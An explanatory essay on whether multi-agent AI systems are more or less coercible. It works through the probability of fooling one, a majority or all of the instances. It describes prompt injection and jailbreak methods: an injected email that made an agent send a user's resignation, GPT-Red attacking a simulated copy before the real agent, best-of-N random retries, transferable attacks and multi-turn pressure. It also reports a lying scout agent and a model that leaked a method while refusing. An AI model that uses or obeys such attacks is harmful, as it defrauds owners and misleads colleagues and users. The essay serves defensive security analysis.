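# Whether splitting an AI system into many instances makes it more or less coercible

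## What it means to coerce an AI system, and the ways to split one

An AI service runs on a language model, such as Claude or GPT, which is a large file of trained numbers. The company hosting the model can run as many copies at once as its computers can hold. Each running copy is an instance, with its own context, meaning the text it is working from. An instance that can act through tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor, is an agent. Two or more agents that exchange messages or share files to do a job form a multi-agent system, and people often call a large one a swarm. Agents now handle money, correspondence and code, so outsiders have reasons to try to make them misbehave. Splitting a system into many instances could make that easier or harder.

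The number of agents alone does not determine much about how coercible a system is. For example, a company could have one agent read suppliers' emails, compare quotes, place orders and approve invoices, or it could have twenty agents share that work. Someone who wants the company to pay a false invoice has only one target if there is a single agent, but that agent controls the whole budget. Twenty agents give the attacker twenty chances, though each success may bring less money. If every payment needs the approval of two agents, fooling one is not enough. But if the agents are copies of one model, an email that fools one may well fool the next, so the second approval adds less protection than it would from a different model.

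### Coercion in the strict sense

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Physical coercion moves or confines the victim's body and requires no action from the victim. Volitional coercion works through the victim's choice, as when a robber demands "your money or your life" and needs the victim to hand the money over. Stealing a server or rewriting a model's weights is roughly the physical coercion of an AI system. An attacker who wants a purchasing agent to send a payment needs the agent to act, so volitional coercion is the relevant kind here.

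Most modern accounts of volitional coercion go back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the slightly simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P coerces Q if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from choosing some action A;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- according to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
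- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q refrains from A;
- Q refrains at least partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose a supplier writes to the purchasing agent that it will stop shipments to the factory unless the agent approves a disputed invoice by noon. Here A is refusing to pay. If the agent believes the message and pays, partly to keep the parts coming, all six conditions hold. If it pays because it has misread the invoice as valid, the last condition fails and nobody has coerced it, although the supplier gets the money in both cases. Whether a language model desires anything is a hard question, but the security problem exists either way, because an agent instructed to keep the factory supplied will treat a stopped shipment as something to avoid.

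A threat proposes to make the recipient worse off and an offer proposes to make the recipient better off, so telling them apart requires a baseline. Nozick considered two baselines, what normally happens and what morally ought to happen. Suppose a supplier that always delivers late promises to deliver on time in return for a bribe. This is an offer compared with the supplier's usual conduct, but a threat compared with what it owes its customers. When the baselines differ, Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers, which makes the supplier's proposal a threat. Critics have attacked both the baselines and the claim that only threats coerce. David Zimmerman, as Kiener recounts, held that an offer can coerce too, if the person who makes it is also blocking the recipient's better options.

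Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls Nozick's line of thinking the "pressure" approach and contrasts it with a rival view, on which coercion is one party's use of a large advantage in power to constrain what another can do. On the rival view, whoever controls an agent's tools and accounts would count as coercing it, even if they never threaten it. The pressure approach is more useful for comparing one agent with twenty, because it ties coercion to a message that some agent receives and a decision that some agent makes.

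In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes coercion, which is making someone hand a thing over, from brute force, which is simply taking it. Coercion requires that the victim have something to lose, understand the demand, and believe that compliance will avert the harm. In Schelling's vocabulary, as Biddle (2020) explains in *Coercion Theory*, deterrence is a threat meant to stop an adversary from starting something, and compellence is a threat meant to make an adversary do something. Both depend on a decision by the target. An attacker who tries to coerce an AI agent into handing over a payment, a file or a password is attempting compellence.

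Schelling also observed that a driver who threatens a collision to get the right of way will have no success against an unmanned vehicle. An AI agent is much like that vehicle, since it has no money or limbs to lose, and its owner bears the loss from a stopped shipment. A threat can still influence the agent if it involves harm to the owner, whose interests the agent has instructions to protect, or harm to the agent itself, such as deletion. A threat to the agent itself will matter only if training has left the model responsive to such threats, and only experiments can show whether it has.

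### Why security tests measure something wider

Persuasion gives the target reasons to weigh, trickery gives it false beliefs, and coercion changes what will happen to it or its owner if it refuses. A supplier persuades the target by truthfully writing that prices go up on Monday, tricks it by falsely writing that the finance director has already approved the order, and coerces it by writing "pay or we stop shipping." If the supplier doesn't intend to stop shipping, it is both coercing and tricking the target.

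The standard terms of AI security don't map neatly onto these distinctions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The term refers to the result, which can be achieved through a threat, a role-play, a request in code or a long friendly conversation. Prompt injection refers to a method, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that this works because language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed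 its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

NIST classifies attacks mainly by what the attacker wants, can control and knows about the model, not by whether the attacker threatens or lies. This is reasonable, partly because real attacks mix their methods. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a support agent that can grant refunds, facing one customer who claims that a refund never arrived and another who threatens harm unless one does. The owner loses the same money in both cases. Nozick's last condition is also hard to check, because it depends on why the target complied, and a log of a model's actions records the payment but leaves the reason uncertain. So testers mostly measure resistance to adversarial pressure, which covers any deliberate attempt to make a system act against its instructions or its owner's interests.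 Coercion in the strict sense is only one kind of adversarial pressure, so a result about tricks may not apply to threats.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. In 2025, outside researchers reported a prompt injection against ChatGPT in an email disguised as a note about restructuring. OpenAI said it worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request about the day's emails. That rate applies only to that attack, that request and that version of the product. NIST warns that such evaluations may understate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do. When a system has many instances, an "attempt" could mean one message to one agent or a whole campaign against the system, and the success rates for the two can differ widely.

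### Four ways to split a system

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools) and their model. Ways of splitting a system differ in which of these vary between instances and in what connects the instances.

The most common split is running identical copies for separate users, though people hardly think of it as a split. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a single underlying model under two names. Anthropic makes Fable, which has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, available to everyone, while organisations apply for access to Mythos. Two customers' copies of Fable normally exchange no messages and make no joint decisions. "The whole" here is just the population of copies,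 which share a model.

A team divides one task among several agents, often with one agent, the orchestrator, planning the job and assigning parts to the others. The team's topology is the pattern of who can message whom. It is a star if everything passes through one agent, a chain if each agent hands its work to the next, and a mesh if all agents can message each other. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how large such teams have become. In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents, all running an early version of Fable 5.2, had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead agent had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the 999 helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead.

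Each of the thousand agents worked in its own sandbox, a virtual machine without internet access, partly because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. All traffic left the sandboxes through one gateway, which led to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. The formal hierarchy is a star, but it doesn't show all the ways the agents could communicate. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, so text from any one of them could in principle reach all the others.

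In a third design, several instances work on the same question, and a vote or another model determines the final answer. The design is called a mixture of agents when several different models answer and another model combines their answers. Anthropic tested a simpler version, in which four agents running the same model each held some of the facts about a decision, such as a hiring or an investment, discussed it, and then voted. Groups of the company's Mythos 5 model picked the better option about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%, while a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. Nobody was attacking these groups. They went wrong because the facts that all members shared favoured the worse option, and the agents holding the decisive facts did not always persuade the others. In another of the company's experiments, 45 agents searched for software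 flaws and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each. That arbiter is a single instance on which the result depends, like the model that combines the answers in a mixture of agents.

Finally, agents with different owners can trade with one another. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each gave an agent a $100 budget and let it buy and sell personal belongings for them, with no human intervention once trading began. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, the company gave some participants a weaker model. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was. People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. In such a market, no single owner can impose a rule on all the agents, and the agents make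 no joint decision that a coercer could control.

A working system usually combines several of these. The twenty purchasing agents might be copies of one model that divide the work, need two approvals for a large order, and bargain with the suppliers' agents.

### Three attackers

A malicious user talks to the system directly. NIST calls this capability query access, and a jailbreak requires no other access. In the purchasing case, the malicious user might be an employee who wants the agent to approve a personal expense.

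OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that prompt injection comes from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The attacker does not need to log in, only to control something the agent will read. Every supplier who can send the company a quotation has that control. A purchasing agent cannot avoid this exposure by reading less, because its job is to read what suppliers send.

The last attacker is a captured member of the team, an agent that already serves someone else because an injection worked on it, someone tampered with its model, or its owner was hostile from the start. Its messages to the other agents look like ordinary work from a colleague. Anthropic built a mild version in which a listener agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace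 research institute, warns that attackers could use the interactions between agents to spread computer viruses and disinformation or to carry out sabotage. This attacker exists only when a system is split, because a lone agent has no colleagues to mislead. Any of the three attackers can use threats as well as deception.

### What "more coercible" could mean

A split system could be more coercible in the sense that at least one instance is more likely to give way. That likelihood depends on how many instances the attacker can reach and how alike they are. This sense is the easiest to test, because a tester can pressure one instance at a time.

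How likely the whole system is to give in is a separate question from how likely one agent is. Schelling drew a similar distinction when writing about war. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 might have frightened Londoners into fleeing, but to Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to coerce its decisions. Soldiers who surrender under fire have been coerced, while their high command is "frustrated but not coerced". Similarly, a purchasing agent can agree to a fraudulent payment while the company, which requires a second approval, pays nothing. But if the orchestrator gives in and the other agents simply carry out its orders, the whole system gives in. There is less evidence on whole systems than on single agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* judges that current evaluations fail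 to measure what agents can do, or tend to do, in groups.

Splitting a system can also change how much is lost when an attack succeeds. OpenAI recommends designing systems to limit this loss, on the assumption that some manipulation will get through. In its refund example, ordinary software caps what the agent can give any one customer, whatever story or threat the agent has accepted. Suppose the single purchasing agent can spend $1 million a month and each of the twenty can spend $50,000. An attacker who succeeds against one of the twenty can get at most $50,000 that month, though a message that works on all twenty can still yield the full $1 million. If most attacks succeed against only one or two agents, the company could suffer more successful frauds a year with twenty agents than with one and still lose less money.

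## How many instances an attacker has to win

Suppose an attacker sends one fraudulent email to each of n purchasing agents, and each agent complies with the same probability, p, which is 5% in all the examples. The attacker's chance of getting money depends on how many agents must comply before a payment goes out. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples assume that the agents are independent, meaning that whether one complies doesn't affect whether another does. Real agents are seldom independent, so these figures are only a starting point.

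### One, all or a majority

If any agent can pay alone, the attacker fails only when all n hold out, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For twenty agents with p = 5%, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Geer applied the same formula to office computers in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), assuming that an infection on any machine spreads to the whole company. With 5,000 computers, a risk of only 1 in 7,200 per machine gives a 50% chance of losing them all. With twenty agents, the attacker has a 50% chance of success when p is about 3.4%.

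If every agent must approve a payment, the attacker has to win all n of them, and the chance of that is pⁿ, where p is the chance of winning one. When p is 5%, the attacker's chance is 0.25% with two agents and about one in three million with five.

A rule that m of the n agents must agree falls in between. The chance that exactly k agents give way is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. The attacker's chance is the sum of these terms from k = m to k = n. If three of five agents must agree, the ten ways for exactly three to give way contribute 0.113%. The cases in which four or five give way add 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%.

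The same arithmetic underlies Condorcet's jury theorem. *Jury Theorems* states that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches one as the group grows. Majority voting therefore protects against an attacker only if p, the chance of fooling a single instance, is below one half. At p = 60%, the attacker fools a majority of five 68% of the time, so the committee is easier to fool than a single member.

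An attacker may also want to block a payment, perhaps one to a rival supplier. If a payment needs k approvals out of n, blocking it takes n − k + 1 agents. Under a three-of-five rule, an attacker needs three agents either to get a payment approved or to block it. If all five must approve, an attacker needs all five to get a payment approved but only one to block it, and has a 23% chance of blocking it. An agent's honest mistake can also block a payment, so requiring unanimity can stop legitimate payments even when nobody is attacking.

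Economists have studied similar structures as a problem of who will contribute to a shared defence. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on a 1983 analysis by Jack Hirshleifer, illustrates them with city walls. A system in which one breach is enough is a weakest-link system, like a city whose safety depends on the lowest point of its only wall. A system in which every agent must give way is a best-shot system, like a city with several walls where only the highest matters. Varian shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as members join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. The formula with a single p leaves out such differences between members. If the members are identical, adding more of them makes no difference in Varian's model.

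Agents in a team often differ, because companies give routine reading to cheaper models. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted a forged record among files that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search to answer a question. A strong model reading the files itself accepted the forgery on 1 of 180 questions, and a cheaper model accepted it on 22. When the strong model sent the cheaper one to read the files and report back, the pair got 20 wrong. With several forgeries at once, the counts were 1 for the strong model, 136 for the cheaper one and 75 for the pair.

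### Agents that give way together

If the agents are copies of one model reading the same email, independence is a poor assumption. A simple correction is to suppose that with probability c all the agents share one outcome, and that otherwise they are independent. Each agent still gives way 5% of the time. The attacker's chance becomes

c × p + (1 − c) × (the chance under independence).

At c = 0.5, the 64% falls to about 35% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 64%), and the 0.12% rises to about 2.6%.

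| c | One of twenty is enough | Both of two are needed | Three of five are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Likeness moves every figure towards 5%, the chance for a single agent. When one breach is enough, this helps the defender, because twenty similar agents give the attacker fewer separate chances than twenty independent ones. When a majority must agree, it hurts the defender, as long as p is below one half. Even a c of 0.1 makes the attacker about five times as likely to win three agents of five. Requiring more approvals can't bring the attacker's chance below c × p. At c = 0.5, an attacker who needed all of a hundred agents would still succeed 2.5% of the time.

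In this model c is also the ordinary correlation coefficient between two agents' outcomes, so a measured correlation can go straight into the formula. The model is crude, however, because a single c for the whole group can't represent cases where an email fools every copy of one AI model and no copy of another.

### The size of the loss

Suppose n agents hold the company's money in equal shares. Each loses its 1/n of the total with probability p, so the expected loss is n × p × 1/n of the total, which is p times the total for any n. Correlation does not affect this, because expected losses add up whether or not the events are independent. If p is 5% and $1 million a month is at stake, the expected loss is $50,000 a month, whether the company has one agent or twenty.

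The pattern of losses is very different, though. A single agent loses nothing in 95% of months and the full $1 million in the other 5%. Twenty independent agents lose something in 64% of months, usually $50,000 or $100,000. They lose $250,000 or more in about one month in 400, and almost never lose everything. At c = 0.5, they lose everything in about one month in 40.

These averages assume one email per agent. An attacker with twenty emails could send them all to the single agent, and if each is an independent attempt, the chance of taking the whole million is 64%. To inflict the same expected loss on twenty agents, the attacker would have to send twenty emails to each, or 400 in all. Splitting the money therefore makes the attacker work harder, unless the attacker can reuse one well-made email for every agent.

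Some things can't be split. If all twenty agents know the same password, any one of them can give it away, and the expected loss rises from 5% to 64% of the password's value.

The loss a coercer can threaten limits how much they can demand. Someone who controls the single agent can threaten the company with a $1 million loss, and the company might reasonably pay any smaller sum to prevent it. Someone who controls one agent of twenty can threaten only a $50,000 loss. Splitting gives coercers more agents to target but less leverage from each. To regain the leverage they would have had over the undivided system, they must control most of the agents at once, which is very unlikely if the agents are independent but much more likely if they are alike.

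### How independent separate versions are

Software engineers ran into correlated failure long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

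Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 such cases would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the students were told not to discuss the work and the common faults appeared at both universities. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistake. They cautioned that their result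 might not extend to other programs, and that voting could still be useful even if it helped less than the theory predicted.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single program. A good part of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of individual failures. Nearly a third of the possible trios still failed on some inputs, mostly because their members shared a mistake.

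Mixing models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. A majority vote among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures were more alike on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This weakens voting as a defence, because an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, while Knight and Leveson drew theirs at random.

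Models also make correlated errors when they give judgements instead of writing code. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Across 1,000 such items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.39), converts this into a number of independent votes. Nine judges count as about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could count as more than about 2.6. If purchasing agents' failures to resist fraudulent emails were equally correlated, an attacker who needed to fool three of five agents would succeed about 2% of the time, and one who needed to fool any of twenty would succeed about 41% of the time. The errors Kohli measured occurred without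 an attack and on sometimes debatable questions, so the correlation under attack could be higher or lower.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of exam questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. That doesn't help much in an exam, since nobody knows in advance which model to believe, but a payment rule can let a single refusal stop the payment. This is an argument for requiring unanimity instead of a majority wherever a false payment would do much more harm than a delayed one.

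### The software monoculture debate

The argument about running the same software on ordinary computers began with the fear of losing them all at once. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and therefore shared the same flaws. They wrote that spare machines protect against random faults but not against an attack that can reach them all, and they recommended using several kinds of system. Bradner (2004) estimated that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from a flaw in one, but doubted that anyone could find more than three.

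Sameness can also raise p. Freedom to Tinker (2004) observed that common products attract more attacks because they are more rewarding targets. The same applies to a language model with many users, since an attack that will work in many places is worth more of an attacker's time.

Schneier (2010), a co-author of the 2003 report, revised its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. Computers that run the same software still differ in their settings, updates and firewalls, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Running two systems well takes more money and expertise than running one, and two systems still provide very little diversity. A mixed network can be less secure, because an attacker can get in through a flaw in any of its components.

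The disagreement is partly about which attacks matter most. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Schneider (2008) and Ken Birman report on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. They concluded that sameness helps against attacks that exploit badly configured machines, because experts can get one standard configuration right more easily than thousands of different ones, but hurts against attacks on flaws in the software itself, because every machine shares them. Diversity is a weakness when the machines trust one another, because the attacker can break into the easiest one and reach the others from there. They advised the Air Force to go ahead but add automatic variation, such as randomising where programs sit in memory, so that the same attack would not work on every machine.

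By the same logic, the purchasing company gains from using different models if they have to approve one another's payments. If each model can pay alone and the agents trust one another's messages, every additional model gives the attacker another way to succeed.

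## Copies of one model: shared weaknesses and shared repairs

A company that runs one model everywhere avoids adding weak links, but all its agents share the same weaknesses. Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers set by training, so they have had the same training in what to refuse. Copies that do the same job usually also have the same system prompt, the standing instructions an operator puts at the start of every context. So an email that fools one purchasing agent is likely to fool the others.

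An attacker can therefore practise on one copy and then attack another. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker, GPT-Red, is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It received a description of the system and access to a simulated agent that closely mirrored the real one. It tried attacks on the simulation and refined them after watching which tools the agent used. Then it attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals: it cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. An outside attacker who worked this way would leave no trace on the real system until the final attempt.

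Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, warns that an attacker can hide instructions in an email without targeting anyone in particular. The same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every agent that summarises it.

### What still differs between copies

A single email will rarely fool every copy. A language model usually picks each word at random from among the likely ones, so the same copy can refuse a request and then grant it a minute later. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in tests repeating harmful requests word for word, a refusal on one run did not rule out a harmful answer on another. An email that works half the time will fool about 500 of 1,000 copies, at random.

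The job an agent is doing matters even more. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Whether the model reasons in writing before acting also matters. In one of Anthropic's tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 19% of the time when it did and 40% of the time when it did not.

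Agents that keep notes between jobs behave even less alike, because each reads the next email with different notes. A fraudster may spend weeks convincing one purchasing agent that a new supplier is reliable, but the other nineteen will have no notes of this. The correlation between identical copies is therefore usually below the perfect correlation (c = 1) in the earlier table, though it is probably higher than the correlation between different models.

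### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack found on one model can also work on models with different weights. Security researchers call this transfer. For *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues ran an automated search on small open models for strings of odd-looking text that would make them answer forbidden requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers could not see.

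*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) examined when jailbreaks transfer between models, using 20 open models from three families and all 380 ordered pairs. It measured how alike two models were by giving both the same 10,000 ordinary prompts and comparing which prompts each model represented internally as similar. In every pair of very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted well whether it would work on the other. Some less similar pairs also shared strong jailbreaks, so even a quite different second model may fail along with the first.

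Newer measurements cover the leading commercial models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to write prompt injections against AI agents. Gray Swan, the security company that runs such competitions, built a benchmark from 1,804 of the attacks that had transferred well between models. Anthropic gives results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, so every successful attack on them transferred from another model. With 15 attempts, an attacker has a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The figure is between 24% and 53% for most of the other companies' models.

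These figures probably overstate how well a typical attack transfers, since Gray Swan chose attacks that transfer well. They may also understate what a determined attacker can do to a particular model. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because people had tailored attacks to them.

A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests. Identical copies are the best case for an attacker who has one, because the same text can get almost any answer from almost any copy. An early version of GPT-Red found a similarly broad type of injection, which OpenAI calls a "fake chain-of-thought" attack. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended its safeguards to cover more of the universal jailbreaks found by its automated testing. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical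 severity for Fable 5.1.

### Trying again

Because models respond partly at random, an attacker who fails can try again. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) describes a program that automates this. It makes small random changes to a forbidden request, such as shuffling or capitalising letters, and sends each version to the model until one gets a harmful answer. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

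The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of attempts, N, roughly according to a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. If a = 3 and b = 0.3, the attacker succeeds on 5% of requests with one attempt, 22% with ten, 47% with a hundred and 69% with a thousand. If every attempt had the same independent 5% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time.

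The rise is slower because some requests are much harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request as having its own unknown probability of success. The easy requests succeed within the first few attempts, and after that most attempts go to requests that rarely succeed. Averaging over many such probabilities can produce a power law, or something close to one.

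Hughes and colleagues used their formula to forecast success rates from a tenth as many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) has since found that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the measured range are risky. Other researchers had reported that the success rate rises faster at very large N, but the paper suggests that this may only reflect the limited size of the test sets.

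Prompt injections show the same slowing, with the first ten attempts adding much more per attempt to the attacker's chance of success than the next ninety. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

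Repeating an attack helps only if the result can differ between attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires either varied text from the attacker or some randomness in how the target or its defences respond. Commercial models' responses normally do vary randomly, so even an unchanged email has a new chance of succeeding with each copy that reads it.

Scoring mistakes also matter more when there are many attempts. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a hundred attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the test only checked for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% when another model graded the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language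 Models* (2026), a study of three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, guards against false successes by counting a success only if at least four of five grading models agree.

### Copies that don't learn from one another

Sending a hundred emails to one agent that starts each time with an empty context is much the same for an attacker as sending one email to each of a hundred copies. In both cases, the attacker can learn from every refusal, while the instance answering the next email has no record of earlier ones. In a human accounts department, a clerk who spots a false invoice can warn the others, which makes the trick harder to repeat.

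The defender's memory therefore has to come from outside the model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's safeguards are now better at using context from several conversations. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be detected, and that real attackers usually know less about their target than testers do.

The purchasing company could do something similar with a shared log. Suppose twenty agents read the same fraudulent email one after another, and each has an independent 5% chance of paying. If the first refusal blocks the email for everyone, the attacker's chance of getting any money falls from 64% to 5%, because the attack ends unless the first agent pays. Even if agents report only half of the emails they refuse, the chance is under 10%. The log works less well if all twenty read the email at the same moment, or if the attacker rewords it enough to get past the block.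 But it makes having many agents an advantage, because each one that resists can protect the rest.

### Long pressure on one instance

An attacker can also stay in one conversation and build on what the agent has already written. Plushcap summarises a test of GPT-5.2 with Promptfoo, a tool for attacking models automatically. Plain harmful requests succeeded 4.3% of the time, a method that designed a better single message 61.0%, and a method that continued the conversation for several turns 78.5%. Most of the increase therefore did not require a long conversation. The gap of 17.5 percentage points between the last two methods is only a rough guide to what the extra turns add, because the methods also differ in design and the whole test took about half an hour.

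Anthropic's tests on election-related requests show a difference in the same direction. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, handled 99.67% of harmful single requests safely but responded appropriately in 90% of the longer adversarial conversations. For Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 91%. Again, the two tests use different cases and scoring, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

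One of these conversations shows that prolonged pressure can work even if the model never agrees to the request. A user asked Mythos 5.1 to construct a list of political supporters with fabricated identities, and rephrased the request several times. The model kept declining, but while explaining itself it described how someone could construct such a list. Anthropic acknowledges that this description could make the task easier. Each new refusal is another chance for a model to reveal something, which the user can then take into a new conversation.

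On this limited evidence, a model resists better in a fresh context than in one that an attacker has worked on for many turns. That doesn't mean a defender should always restart its agents, because an attacker with twenty messages can split them across twenty short conversations, and many short attempts can succeed where a single one would fail. To find out whether one long conversation or many short ones work better for the attacker, testers would need to compare them using the same total number of messages.

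Restarting an agent erases the attacker's progress, but also any suspicion the agent has formed. The purchasing company might do best to start a new instance for each invoice and list refused invoices in a record the supplier can't edit. A persistent supplier would then be unable to press one instance through a long conversation or have each attempt treated as unrelated to the last. Developers are also working on the models themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

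### One repair for every copy

Sameness is an advantage when a developer finds a weakness before an attacker uses it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio tested an early version of the model with its outer biological safeguards switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Versions with full safeguards refused these requests throughout. After SecureBio reported the weakness, and before the public release on November 17, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. A repair to the weights reaches every copy that runs the new version, whereas a company with ten different models would need ten repairs. A mistake in training spreads just as widely.

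OpenAI trained GPT-Red to help find and repair weaknesses on a much larger scale. The training used self-play, with GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models learning at the same time. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what would count as a successful attack. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, familiar attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied ones.

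To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar problems, OpenAI rebuilt the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' work and had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. It could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 and did not release GPT-Red to the public.

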